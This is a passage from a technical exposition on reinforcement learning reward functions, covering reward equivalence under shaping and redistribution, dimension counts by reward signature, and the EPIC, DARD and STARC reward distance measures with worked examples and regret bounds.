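The class contains many other state-action rewards, because adding the expected shaping for any potential gives another one. Kang points out that we can't tell them apart from an expert's behaviour in that environment, however much data we collect.

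These equivalent rewards are easy to miss if the theorem's changes are applied one at a time. Among state-action rewards, S'-redistribution alone changes nothing, and shaping alone can only add a constant. But Skalse and Abate note that combining them can produce other state-action rewards. Shaping first makes the reward depend on the next state, and S'-redistribution then averages over next states to give a different state-action reward.

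A reward that depends only on the state can't represent every equivalence class, even in a single environment. Consider three rooms in a ring, where the agent can either stay in its room or move to the next one. We can make it keep moving with a state-action reward of 1 for each move.

No reward R(s) can make always moving on the only optimal policy. An agent in the room with the highest reward could stay there and collect that reward at every step. Always moving on can be optimal only if all three rooms have the same reward, and then every policy is equally good. Making the reward depend on the room the agent enters doesn't help, because R(s') is equivalent to a reward on the room it leaves. The reward has to distinguish between moving and staying, so it can depend on the action or on both rooms, as R(s,s') does.

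In some environments, R(s) is enough. In the running example without quit, suppose the agent gets 0 in A, 4 in B and 5 in C. Safe leads to B, so it is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Risky leads to B or C with equal probability, so it is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 5) = 4.05. This reward orders all policies as the original does, although it leaves out the extra 0.5 for safe. This is possible because the only choice is between safe and risky, and those actions lead to different states. If both actions always led to B, no reward on states could make one better than the other.

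### Counting dimensions

We can measure how much each signature can express by counting the independent numbers that remain after we treat equivalent rewards as the same. The three-room example has three states, two actions and no terminal state. We leave scaling out of the count for now.

| Signature | For all dynamics | In one environment |
|---|---|---|
| R(s,a,s') | 18 − 3 = 15 | 3 |
| R(s,s') | 9 − 3 = 6 | at most 3 |
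| R(s,a) | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| R(s) | 3 − 1 = 2 | at most 2 |

In the first column, we subtract the number of dimensions of the shaping terms that fit the signature. For R(s,a,s'), all shaping terms fit, and we subtract 3 because a potential has one number for each of the three states and different potentials give different shaping terms. For R(s,a) and R(s), only constant shaping terms fit, so we subtract 1.

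These figures hold only when γ is below 1. If γ were 1, a constant potential would add nothing to the reward. The shaping terms would then span two dimensions instead of three, and no nonzero constant would be a shaping term.

When the dynamics may change, R(s,a) can represent only 5 of the 15 dimensions of reward equivalence classes. Rewards of the form g(s,a) + h(s') have 8 dimensions, but subtracting the 3 shaping dimensions leaves the same 5. The other 10 dimensions require rewards whose dependence on the next state can't be reduced to a separate term h(s').

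When the dynamics are fixed, only the average reward for each state and action matters. The 18 numbers of a transition reward therefore reduce to 6 averages, and expected shaping removes another 3 dimensions. This leaves 3, the same as for state-action rewards. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that, in general, |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions remain for |S| states and |A| actions. With 100 states and four actions, that is 300 dimensions for either signature. When the dynamics may change, transition rewards have 39,900 dimensions and state-action rewards have 399.

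The figure for R(s) is an upper bound because some environments make more state rewards equivalent. According to Kang, state rewards are unique up to a constant exactly when only constant potentials have an expected shaping term that depends on s alone. The ring of rooms meets this condition. Moving and staying lead to the same average potential only if each room has the same potential as the next, so R(s) has its full 2 dimensions. If moving had no effect in any room, every potential's expected shaping term would depend on s alone, the count would fall to 0, and no state reward could affect the ordering of policies.

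R(s,s') also loses dimensions when actions have the same effect. In the ring, it reaches all 3 dimensions because it can reward staying and moving separately in each room. If both actions had the same effect, it could not favour one over the other.

Scaling is counted separately because it does not remove a dimension in the same way. All positive multiples of a reward are equivalent under scaling, but a reward and its negative are not. In three dimensions, each direction from the zero reward is one class, so the classes correspond to the points on a sphere, plus one class for the zero reward.

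The counts also limit what we can learn about a reward from behaviour in several environments. If the agent earns a bonus of known size for acting randomly, its action probabilities show how much better one action is than another, so scaling is no longer ambiguous. With three states and two actions, each environment gives at most three independent numbers.

A state-action reward has 5 unknowns, so two environments can be enough. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that two suitably different environments determine such a reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition on the two environments, including when they differ only in their discount rates. A transition reward has 15 unknowns, and if only the dynamics vary, we need at least five environments to determine it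 up to shaping.

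## Measuring reward distance with EPIC when the dynamics may change

A reward learned from data is almost never exactly equivalent to the true one, so its designer needs to know how far off it is, not just whether the two are equivalent. The usual test is to train an agent on the learned reward and watch what it does. Gleave and colleagues point out that this is slow and that a bad result may be due to the training rather than the reward. A good result can also mislead. Suppose a user ranks three destinations and the learned reward swaps the last two. The agent still goes to the best destination, but if a change in the environment closes it off, the agent goes to the worst one.

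Gleave and colleagues compare reward functions directly, using a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for rewards that are equivalent for all dynamics. Its definition uses neither a trained policy nor the dynamics.

### Why subtraction is a poor distance

The obvious distance between two rewards, the root mean square of their differences across transitions, can be nonzero even when both rank all policies alike. In the running example, the shaped reward ranks policies the same way as the original, but differs from it by −2, −2, 7, 0 and −10 on the five possible transitions, which gives a root mean square of 5.6.

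Raising the original reward for safe from 0.5 to 1 makes safe worth 4.6, while risky is still worth 4.5, so the best action changes. Only one transition's reward differs, by 0.5, and the root mean square difference is 0.22. Measured by subtraction, this harmful change is 25 times closer to the original reward than the harmless one.

Scale causes the same problem. Skalse and colleagues note in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a large constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that are numerically almost identical but rank policies in opposite orders.

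### The canonical form

EPIC first removes the shaping by replacing each reward with a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by a shaping term. The evaluator chooses a distribution over states and another over actions. Let S and S' be two independent draws from the first, and U a draw from the second. The canonical form is

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',U,S') − R(s,U,S') − γR(S,U,S')].

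The formula is easier to read if we write M(s) for the average reward for leaving s, which is E[R(s,U,S')], and M̄ for the average of M over states:

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γM(s') − M(s) − γM̄

Suppose we shape R with a potential Φ whose average over states is μ. Each M(s) then changes by γμ − Φ(s), and the four parts of the formula change as follows.

| Part of the formula | What shaping adds |
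|---|---|
| R(s,a,s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γM(s') | γ²μ − γΦ(s') |
| −M(s) | Φ(s) − γμ |
| −γM̄ | γμ − γ²μ |

The right-hand column adds up to zero. The first expectation removes the potential of the state reached, the second removes the potential of the state left, and the third removes the constants left by the other two. These constants cancel because S and S' come from the same distribution and so have the same average potential.

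The canonical form is a shaped version of R, with M(s) plus a constant as the potential. Two rewards with the same canonical form therefore differ only by a shaping term.

To apply this to the running example, we need a reward for every combination of state, action and next state, including impossible ones. Let both actions do the same thing in B, C and T, and draw states and actions uniformly. Under the original reward, M is 0.25 in A (the average of 0.5 and 0), 4 in B, 6 in C and 0 in T, with an overall average of 2.5625. The canonical reward for the safe step from A to B is

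0.5 + 0.9 × 4 − 0.25 − 0.9 × 2.5625 = 1.54.

Under the shaped reward, M is 0.95, 6.7, −1.3 and 2.7, with an average of 2.2625. The same step now gives

−1.5 + 0.9 × 6.7 − 0.95 − 0.9 × 2.2625 = 1.54.

| Transition | Original | Shaped | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B, safe | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.54 |
| A to B, risky | 0 | −2 | 1.04 |
| A to C, risky | 0 | 7 | 2.84 |
| B to T | 4 | 4 | −2.31 |
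| C to T | 6 | −4 | −2.31 |

The canonical form is for comparing rewards and can be unsafe to train on. Its potential at T is not zero, so it gives a reward of −2.31 for every step after the episode ends. A training program that stops at T would leave out these rewards, which could change the best policy in a task where episodes differ in length.

### From canonical forms to a distance

The canonical form still depends on the scale of the reward. To remove this, EPIC draws transitions from a third distribution, called the coverage distribution, looks up both canonical rewards for each one, and computes their Pearson correlation ρ. The distance is

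D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Perfectly correlated rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71 and exact opposites 1. Correlation ignores positive scaling and added constants. (It has no value if one of the canonical rewards is constant, as happens when a reward consists of nothing but shaping.)

The square root makes EPIC satisfy the triangle inequality, so the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. This helps when the true reward is hard to query. A benchmark's designers can build a substitute once that is easier to query. If the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward, any learned reward within 0.1 of the substitute is within 0.15 of the true one.

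In the running example, with uniform and independent sampling throughout, the EPIC distance from the original reward is 0 for the shaped reward and 0.034 for the version that gives 1 for safe. EPIC orders these correctly, unlike subtraction, but a distance of 0.034 is still enough to change the best action. The two actions were already close in value, and an agent that switches to safe loses only 0.4.

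### What happens to restricted signatures

The canonical form often depends on different variables than the original reward. For a reward R(s), the average reward for leaving s is R(s), so R(s) cancels and only a function of the next state remains. For a reward R(s'), that average is the same in every state. Below, R̄ is the average of R over states.

| Signature | Canonical form |
|---|---|
| R(s) | γ(R(s') − R̄) |
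| R(s') | R(s') − R̄ |
| R(s,a) | R(s,a) − M(s) + γ(M(s') − M̄) |
| R(s,s') | a function of s and s' |
| R(s,a,s') | a function of s, a and s' |

The first two rows differ only by the factor γ, so a reward for being in a state and a reward for entering it have an EPIC distance of 0. This agrees with the earlier result that the two are equivalent. Without the canonical form, they look unrelated. Take two states worth 0 and 1, and draw s and s' uniformly and independently:

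| Values of s and s' | R(s) | R(s') | Canonical form of R(s) | Canonical form of R(s') |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The raw rewards have a correlation of zero, which gives a Pearson distance of 0.71. The canonical forms are perfectly correlated.

For a state-action reward, the canonical form is a function of s and a plus a function of s', like the members of the closed set described earlier. It is independent of s' only if M is the same in every state. In the running example, M varies between states, so the canonical reward for risky is 1.04 or 2.84 depending on which state the agent reaches.

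A comparison tool that accepts only R(s,a) therefore can't store the result, even when both rewards it compares have that form. This restriction is easy to adopt by accident. For example, the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model as R(s,a) from the start.

Such a tool could skip the canonical form and correlate the two state-action rewards directly. Shaping can only add a constant to such rewards, so in a task without terminal states, the raw Pearson distance between two of them is 0 exactly when they are equivalent, provided the sampling covers every state and action. The raw distance between the two versions of the running example is 0.032, close to the EPIC distance of 0.034. But the tool could not compare either version with a shaped reward, because it cannot represent one.

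### Choosing the sampling distributions

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0 whichever distributions the evaluator picks. For other pairs, the choice affects the answer.

The state and action distributions determine how much one odd reward value can disturb the canonical form. Gleave and colleagues work this out exactly. If the reward for a single transition from x to x' by action u rises by λ, the correction that EPIC adds to the reward changes by at most

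λ(1 + γP(x))P(u)P(x'),

where P is the probability of drawing that state or action. With uniform sampling in the running example, this is 1.225 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.15, times λ. If nearly all the probability were on one state and one action, it could approach 1.9λ. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend spreading the probability widely.

The coverage distribution determines which disagreements between rewards count. The reward in a state has no effect on the distance if neither the coverage distribution nor the state distribution produces that state. But covering all transitions equally puts much of the weight on ones that can't happen. Gleave and colleagues advise broad coverage of plausible transitions, which they usually get from an agent acting at random.

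This advice partly conflicts with the theory. Skalse and colleagues point out that some of the theoretical results fail if the coverage distribution differs from the one used in the canonical form, which draws s, a and s' independently. The canonical reward is guaranteed to average zero only when the two distributions match, and the proof of the regret bound below relies on that zero average. Random behaviour doesn't produce independent draws, because the next state depends on the current one.

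In a large environment, a program estimates the distance from samples:

1. Draw a batch of transitions (s,a,s') from the coverage distribution.
2. Draw a second batch of actions and next states from the other two distributions.
3. For each transition in the first batch, use the second batch to estimate M(s) and M(s'), and add γM(s') − M(s) to the reward.
4. Do the same for the other reward function and compute the correlation.

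The program can leave out γM̄, because adding a constant doesn't change the correlation. But it has to evaluate the reward for pairs of states it drew separately, so the reward function must accept any next state.

### Tests on hand-written rewards

Gleave and colleagues first compared rewards in a three-by-three grid, where they could compute the distance exactly. Two of the rewards, *Sparse* and *Dense*, look nothing alike, but the distance between them is 0 because *Dense* is a scaled and shaped version of *Sparse*.

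Two other rewards, *Path* and *Cliff*, have a distance of 0.27, although they share an optimal policy when every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the best route under *Cliff* runs along the top row instead of the middle one, because it is better to take a penalty of 1 than to risk a fall with a penalty of 4. Someone who trained agents only without slipping might conclude that the two rewards were interchangeable.

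In the second test, *PointMass*, an agent accelerates left or right along a line. The sparse reward is 1 when the agent is within 0.05 of the centre, and the dense reward adds shaping based on its distance from the centre. Gleave and colleagues also made a version of each with a penalty for strong acceleration. EPIC gave a distance of less than 0.001 for each equivalent pair. Two other distance measures, which they devised as baselines, gave 0.58 and 0.56 for a sparse reward and its shaped version.

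The baseline that gave 0.58 measures the distance from one reward to the closest member of the other reward's equivalence class. The true distance is zero for equivalent rewards, but in a continuous environment the baseline has to search for the closest member by gradient descent, and here the search ended far from it. In tasks with more variables, the estimates often exceeded 1, the largest value this distance can take.

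The baseline that gave 0.56 is the Pearson distance between the total returns of whole episodes. Shaping changes each return by −Φ(s₀). If every episode starts in the same state, this doesn't affect the distance, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. But *PointMass* starts episodes in random places, so the change varies between episodes. Giving two starting states very different potentials can push the distance towards 0 or 1, whatever the original rewards were.

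Comparing returns can still reveal similarities that EPIC misses. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the EPIC distance between running rewards and backflipping rewards was about 0.71, as if they had nothing in common. The return-based distance was lower when the two rewards favoured the same direction.

EPIC is also fairly fast to compute. A quick version with 4,096 samples in each batch made 25 comparisons in *PointMass* in 17 seconds, with 95% confidence intervals at most about 0.02 wide. Gleave and colleagues estimate that training policies on the rewards would have taken about four hours.

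### The regret bound

Suppose an agent learns an optimal policy for R_B when the true reward is R_A. Its regret is the expected return it gives up, measured by R_A, compared with an optimal policy for R_A. For finite sets of states and actions, Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16K‖R_A‖ D(R_A,R_B)/(1 − γ).

Here ‖R_A‖ is the root mean square of R_A over the coverage distribution. K comes from the coverage condition. At any time step, the probability that either optimal policy makes a given transition must be at most K times the probability that the coverage distribution gives that transition. If either policy might make a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no K is large enough, so there is no guarantee.

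The number 16 is the product of three factors:

- At each time step, the expected rewards under R_A and R_B differ by at most K times their average absolute difference over the coverage distribution. Discounting adds these up to K/(1 − γ), and the regret involves two policies, which gives a factor of 2.
- Once we scale both canonical rewards to have a root mean square of 1, the root mean square of their difference is twice the EPIC distance. This gives another 2.
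- Undoing the scaling multiplies the result by the size of R_A's canonical form. That is at most 4‖R_A‖, because the canonical form has four terms, none of them larger than R_A in root mean square.

The bound applies even to unseen dynamics, as long as the coverage condition holds. A uniform coverage distribution always satisfies this condition, with K at most the number of combinations of s, a and s'.

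The bound can be very loose. For the version of the running example that gives a reward of 1 for safe, K is 32, ‖R_A‖ is 3.61 and the distance is 0.034, so the bound is more than 600, while the true regret is 0.4. Leaving implausible transitions out of the coverage distribution lowers K, but the theorem is mainly useful because it guarantees that regret shrinks to zero along with the distance.

### Two criticisms

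Skalse and colleagues extend the bound from optimal policies to any pair of policies, but they object to how it measures loss. The bound grows with the size of the reward, while a designer wants to know how much of the achievable return is at risk. They therefore measure loss against the gap between the best and worst expected return. They prove that, whatever the dynamics, some pairs of rewards have an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 0 even though an agent trained on one loses this entire gap under the other.

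Their construction masks the disagreement between two rewards by adding to both a large term that makes no difference on average. In the running example, we add 1,000 to the original reward when risky reaches B and subtract 1,000 when it reaches C. We then make the same changes to the negative of the original reward. The changes average zero, so risky is still better under the first reward, at 4.5 against 4.1, and safe is better under the second, at −4.1 against −4.5. The two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, but the large shared term dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance between them is only 0.009.

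This doesn't contradict the regret bound, because ‖R_A‖ is now about 250 while the range of expected returns is 0.4. If the environment is known and won't change, the objection is decisive, since EPIC assigns a near-zero distance to two opposite rewards.

It is weaker if the dynamics may change. Suppose risky reaches C with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5. Under both rewards, the additions then average 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 1,000 = 200, which makes risky much the better choice. The two rewards favor different choices only when the probability is very close to 0.5. The range of achievable returns also depends on the dynamics, so a distance that ignores the dynamics can't adjust for that range.

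The second criticism is that the EPIC distance can be positive between rewards that order policies identically under all dynamics. The proof in *STARC* uses the kind of pair described earlier, in which both rewards are nonzero only for one action in one state x. The first reward is 1 if that action leads back to x and a small positive ε if it leads to another state y. The second reward swaps these two values.

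The distance between them can be large. With two states, two actions, uniform sampling and γ = 0.9, it is 0.36 when ε is 0.5, which is more than the distance between *Path* and *Cliff*. As ε approaches 0, it rises to 0.77, which exceeds the distance between two uncorrelated rewards.

Gleave and colleagues had already conceded that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, and argued that no distance can give one in arbitrary environments. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies may earn the same, and then the regret is zero for any pair of rewards. That answers only part of the criticism, because the pair in *STARC* has zero regret in every environment, and a better distance could reflect this. A stronger reply is that the two rewards rank individual trajectories differently, which matters to someone who uses a reward to judge recorded behaviour. But a large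 EPIC distance doesn't prove that a reward is bad for choosing policies.

Skalse and colleagues also tested EPIC on rewards not designed to break it. They generated random environments with 32 states and four actions and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. EPIC distance had a correlation of 0.778 with the regret of optimal policies. The scaling and distance matter as much as the canonical form. When they kept the canonical form but based the other two on the largest values instead of root mean squares, the correlation fell to 0.052.

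### EPIC distance and benchmark scores

If the EPIC distance is low, an agent that finds an optimal policy will have low regret. In practice, training often stops well short of an optimal policy, and a recent experiment suggests that EPIC then predicts poorly which reward will work best.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function, a program trains a policy on it, and the model revises the function based on the results. Each environment has a hand-written reference reward that the language model doesn't see. The study measured the EPIC distance between the best generated reward in each round and this reference reward. It covered four published methods, with ten runs of five rounds each, on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and four movement tasks in the MuJoCo simulator.

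The generated rewards were much closer to the reference than random rewards were. On Meta-World, the average distance from the reference was about 0.2 for three methods, about 0.3 for the fourth, and 0.65 for random rewards. Revising the rewards didn't bring them closer. Between the first round and the last, the distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and Meta-World task and rose in ten.

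Distance also hardly correlated with the trained policy's benchmark score. The rank correlation was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo, although it reached ±0.4 on single tasks. If rewards closer to the reference produced better policies, the correlation would be clearly negative.

This is good evidence against using EPIC to pick the best of several reasonable rewards for a fixed amount of training. EPIC is designed to ignore shaping, but shaping can greatly affect how fast an agent learns. Two rewards at distance 0 can therefore produce very different scores after a million steps.

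The result doesn't refute the regret bound, which concerns optimal policies. Nearly all the rewards in the comparison were fairly close to the reference, so the result also doesn't show that EPIC fails to distinguish good rewards from bad ones. Gleave and colleagues found that distance predicted performance for learned rewards in a maze, where the bad rewards were about ten times as far from the true reward as the good ones.

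The measurements had limits too. The transitions came only from a policy that was already competent, so the distance could miss disagreements about what an agent does while it is still learning. The measurements used 1,024 transitions and 128 samples for the canonical form, while the main experiments by Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 of each. On Meta-World, the benchmark score is the share of episodes in which the robot succeeds, but the reference reward also gives credit for intermediate steps such as reaching and grasping, so even a perfect copy of the reference reward might not give the best score.

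A reference reward can also fail to capture what the designer wants. On a different benchmark of simulated humanoids, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place could earn over 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling. A generated reward at distance 0 from such a reference would favour the same behaviour.

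## Measuring reward distance when the dynamics are known

Computing an EPIC distance requires rewards for transitions that may never happen. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10-by-10 grid on which the agent moves one square at a time. If the agent has four actions, a transition reward has 40,000 values, but the agent can encounter fewer than 400 of them.

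A hand-written reward function usually gives reasonable values for impossible transitions. A learned reward may not, because its training data contain nothing similar. Wulfe and colleagues imagine a home robot that jumps across a room in a single time step. A model trained on real movements could give this jump any reward.

Such errors also distort the comparison on transitions that do happen. Suppose a learned reward for the running example is right on every possible transition but gives 20 for the impossible jump from A to T. With uniform sampling, the average reward for leaving A rises from 0.25 to 5.19. EPIC subtracts this average from every reward for leaving A, so the canonical rewards for safe and risky are wrong too.

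Rewards of the form R(s) or R(s,a) don't have this problem because the next state isn't an input. EPIC still pairs states that can't follow each other, but it evaluates the reward in each state separately. A learned R(s,a) can still be inaccurate for actions that are rare in its training data. R(s,s') has the same problem as R(s,a,s').

A designer who needs a reward that depends on the next state can't drop the next state from it. But if the dynamics are known, the designer can instead compare rewards on the transitions that are possible under those dynamics.

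### DARD

Wulfe and colleagues' Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) replaces EPIC's independent draws with a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving s when the action is random and the next state comes from this model. The transformed reward is

R(s,a,s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γL(s,s').

Here L(s,s') is the average reward for going from a state that could follow s to a state that could follow s'. DARD then computes the same correlation-based distance as EPIC, which ranges from 0 to 1.

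Let P(s) be the average potential of the state that follows s. Shaping changes the first three parts of the formula by a total of γ²P(s') − γP(s), because the potentials of s and s' cancel. This total is constant in EPIC but depends on s and s' in DARD, so DARD's formula also needs L. Shaping changes L by γP(s') − P(s), so subtracting γL cancels the change in the first three parts.

In the running example, with random actions, m(A) is 0.25, m(B) is 4 and L(A,B) is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 6 = 4.5. The transformed reward for the safe step is 0.5 + 3.6 − 0.25 − 4.05 = −0.2. The risky step gets −0.7 if it leads to B and 1.1 if it leads to C. Transforming the shaped reward gives the same three values.

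The term L can still involve impossible transitions. Suppose B led to D and C led to E. For a step from A to B, L would include the reward for going from C to D, which can't happen. Wulfe and colleagues accept this because such transitions stay close to s and s', so a learned reward is less likely to be badly wrong on them than on a jump across the room.

### Testing DARD on learned rewards

Wulfe and colleagues compared several rewards with the true one in two environments. In *Bouncing Balls*, an agent steers to a goal while avoiding randomly moving balls. In *Reacher*, a simulated arm must move its tip to a target. They also trained a policy on each reward and measured the policy's return under the true reward.

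One hand-written reward equals the shaped reward on feasible transitions and is random noise on all others. Two neural networks learned to predict the shaped reward, one from real transitions and one from randomly combined states and actions like those EPIC uses. A third network learned from preferences between pairs of trajectories. The distances below use transitions from an agent that acts at random.

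| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Noise on infeasible transitions | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Learned from real transitions | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from random combinations | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
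| Learned from preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The noisy reward trains as good a policy as the shaped reward, and DARD gives it a distance of 0. In *Bouncing Balls*, its EPIC distance is 0.642, the same as the raw Pearson distance between the true and shaped rewards. This is likely because the noise averages out to about zero, so EPIC subtracts almost nothing and leaves the shaping in place.

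The two networks trained on the shaped reward show that impossible transitions also cause the problem with learned rewards. In *Bouncing Balls*, training on random combinations cuts the EPIC distance from 0.690 to 0.014, although both networks lead to equally good policies. This remedy requires a reward value for impossible transitions, which a formula can provide but a person watching real behaviour can't.

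In *Reacher*, the reward learned from preferences trains a policy whose return is 60% lower than that of the policy trained with the reward learned from real transitions. Under EPIC, the preference-based reward is slightly closer to the true reward than the other is, though the difference could be due to chance. Under DARD, it is farther away, but only by 0.014, which is little indication of how much worse its policy performs.

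DARD also worked with learned transition models. One exception was *Reacher* with transitions from an expert, where the distance for the preference-based reward fell from 0.251 to 0.210. The expert keeps the arm near the target, but the model predicted movements that were too large, so it often placed the arm clearly outside the target area, where the rewards were easier to predict. Errors in the model can't create a distance between two rewards that differ only by shaping and scaling, but they can hide real differences between other rewards. For example, if a driving model never predicts a crash, two rewards that disagree only about crashes may look alike. Including crashes in the transitions used for the comparison would reveal the difference.

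### Smooth rewards

DARD works poorly when nearby transitions have nearly the same reward. This is common in robotics, where time steps are short and the reward is often a smooth function such as the distance to a goal. Subtracting the rewards of nearby transitions then leaves only small differences, so small errors in a learned reward can dominate the comparison.

Wulfe and colleagues demonstrate this in *Point Maze*, one of the environments from the original EPIC experiments. For a learned reward, the DARD distance was 0.195 and the EPIC distance was 0.015. When they made the time step five times as long, the DARD distance fell to 0.016 and the EPIC distance to 0.006. The learned reward did train a worse policy with the short time step, so the correct distance in that case was not zero. EPIC had an advantage in this environment because the true reward ignores the next state and the learned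 reward largely ignored it too, so impossible transitions did little to distort the EPIC distance.

They also lengthened the time steps in *Reacher* and added a reward for reaching the goal, so that nearby transitions would differ more. The results in the table therefore come from an environment adapted to suit DARD.

### Objections to DARD

Skalse and colleagues object that DARD's transformed reward, unlike EPIC's canonical form, generally isn't a shaped version of the original, because L can't always be split into one part for s and another for s', as a shaping term can. They also note that nobody has shown that the transformed reward always keeps the original ranking, that transforming it a second time can change it again, and that DARD has no proven regret bound.

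Their example of interference from impossible transitions has three states in a ring. In each state, both actions lead to the next state in the ring. Two rewards are zero on every possible transition, but on impossible ones, the first gives 1 for one action and the second gives 1 for the other. Every policy therefore gets zero reward under both, yet the DARD distance between them is positive (0.998 with uniform sampling and γ = 0.9).

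This example depends on how we choose the transitions to compare. Skalse and colleagues draw s and s' independently, so their samples include impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues use transitions from real behaviour, and on those both transformed rewards are zero. Their correlation is therefore undefined, but rewards on impossible transitions have no influence. The example with states D and E illustrates the flaw in L better, because it involves an impossible transition even when the data come from real behaviour.

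A more serious objection is that DARD removes shaping but not S'-redistribution. It uses the dynamics to choose which rewards to look up, but still compares rewards for individual next states, even when only their average affects the choice of policy.

### STARC

Skalse and colleagues designed Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) to remove both. STARC is a family of distances with three steps:

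1. Replace each reward with a canonical form that is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping and S'-redistribution.
2. Divide each canonical form by its size, so that scale doesn't matter. If it is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

The designer can choose how to do each step, within limits. The canonical form must be a linear function of the reward and must differ from the reward only by shaping and redistribution. The size and the final distance can each use any norm, such as the root of the sum of squares.

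The canonical form that Skalse and colleagues use in their experiments is called value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. It starts with any fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, and computes that policy's value function V under the reward. The canonical reward is then

Σ τ(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') − V(s) + γV(s')].

By the Bellman equation, this equals Q(s,a) − V(s), the advantage of action a over the fixed policy. The sum runs over all next states, so the result depends only on s and a. Shaping lowers Q(s,a) and V(s) by the same Φ(s), and redistribution changes neither, so the advantage stays the same.

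In the running example, a policy that chooses safe and risky equally often has a value of (4.1 + 4.5)/2 = 4.3 in A. The canonical reward is therefore −0.2 for safe and +0.2 for risky. After shaping, the values are 2.1 for safe, 2.5 for risky and 2.3 for the policy, so the canonical rewards are still −0.2 and +0.2. Canonical rewards are zero in the other states, where the agent has no real choice.

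This table compares the three measures on pairs of rewards from earlier sections. We use random actions for DARD and STARC, and halve the STARC distance so that it also runs from 0 to 1.

| Pair of rewards | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and transition-shaped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original and stored average | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Original and version paying 1 for safe | 0.034 | 0.19 | 1 |
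| Opposite rewards masked by ±1,000 | 0.009 | 0.0003 | 1 |

The stored average (the shaped reward averaged over next states) gives the same ranking of policies as the original reward, but EPIC and DARD give a large distance between the two. They also give almost no distance between the two opposite rewards in the last row. STARC correctly gives a small distance for the first pair and a large one for the second.

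In these cases, EPIC and DARD detect real properties of the rewards, but these properties don't affect which policy is best. The stored average ranks single trajectories differently from the original reward, and B is by far the better outcome under both masked rewards.

The version that gives a reward of 1 for safe has a STARC distance of 1, even though choosing safe loses only 0.4, because 0.4 is the whole difference between the best and worst policies here. If we add the option to quit for a reward of 3, the range of returns grows to 1.5, and the STARC distance falls to 0.16.

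Skalse and colleagues say that V can come from a different environment, even one designed to make it easy to compute. This works for shaping but fails for redistribution. Suppose we compute V in an environment where risky reaches C with probability 0.1, and compare the original reward with the version that adds 1,000 at B and subtracts 1,000 at C. The extra rewards average 800 for risky, so they raise V(A) by 400. The two canonical forms are then very different even though the rewards are equivalent in the environment we care about, so V has to come from that environment.

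### What a STARC distance guarantees

A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards order all policies the same way in the given environment. Skalse and colleagues also prove two properties for distances above 0.

The first property is soundness. Write J₁ and J₂ for a policy's expected return under R₁ and R₂, and suppose R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁,R₂),

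where d is the STARC distance and U depends on the environment but not on the rewards. If the distance is small, an agent that moves from π₁ to π₂ can lose only a small share of the range of returns. Since this holds for any two policies, it also covers training that stops before it reaches the optimum.

Completeness is the reverse guarantee. For some positive number L, again fixed by the environment, there are always two policies that R₂ ranks in this way and for which the loss is at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁,R₂). A large STARC distance therefore always means that some policy change that improves return under R₂ substantially lowers it under R₁.

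The reason for both is geometric. We can describe a policy by how often it makes each transition, counting later transitions less. Its expected return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so each reward defines a direction in the space of frequencies. The canonical form removes the parts of the reward that add the same amount to every policy's return. If the directions that remain are close, the two rewards can't differ much in how they compare policies. If the angle between them is wide, we can find two policies with equal returns under R₂ but clearly different returns under R₁, because the achievable frequencies contain a small ball and we can pick two opposite points on it.

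Any two distances with both properties therefore agree up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect to improve on STARC substantially. However, the theorems don't specify how large the constants are, and the choice of norms made a considerable difference in the paper's experiments.

### How well the distances predict regret

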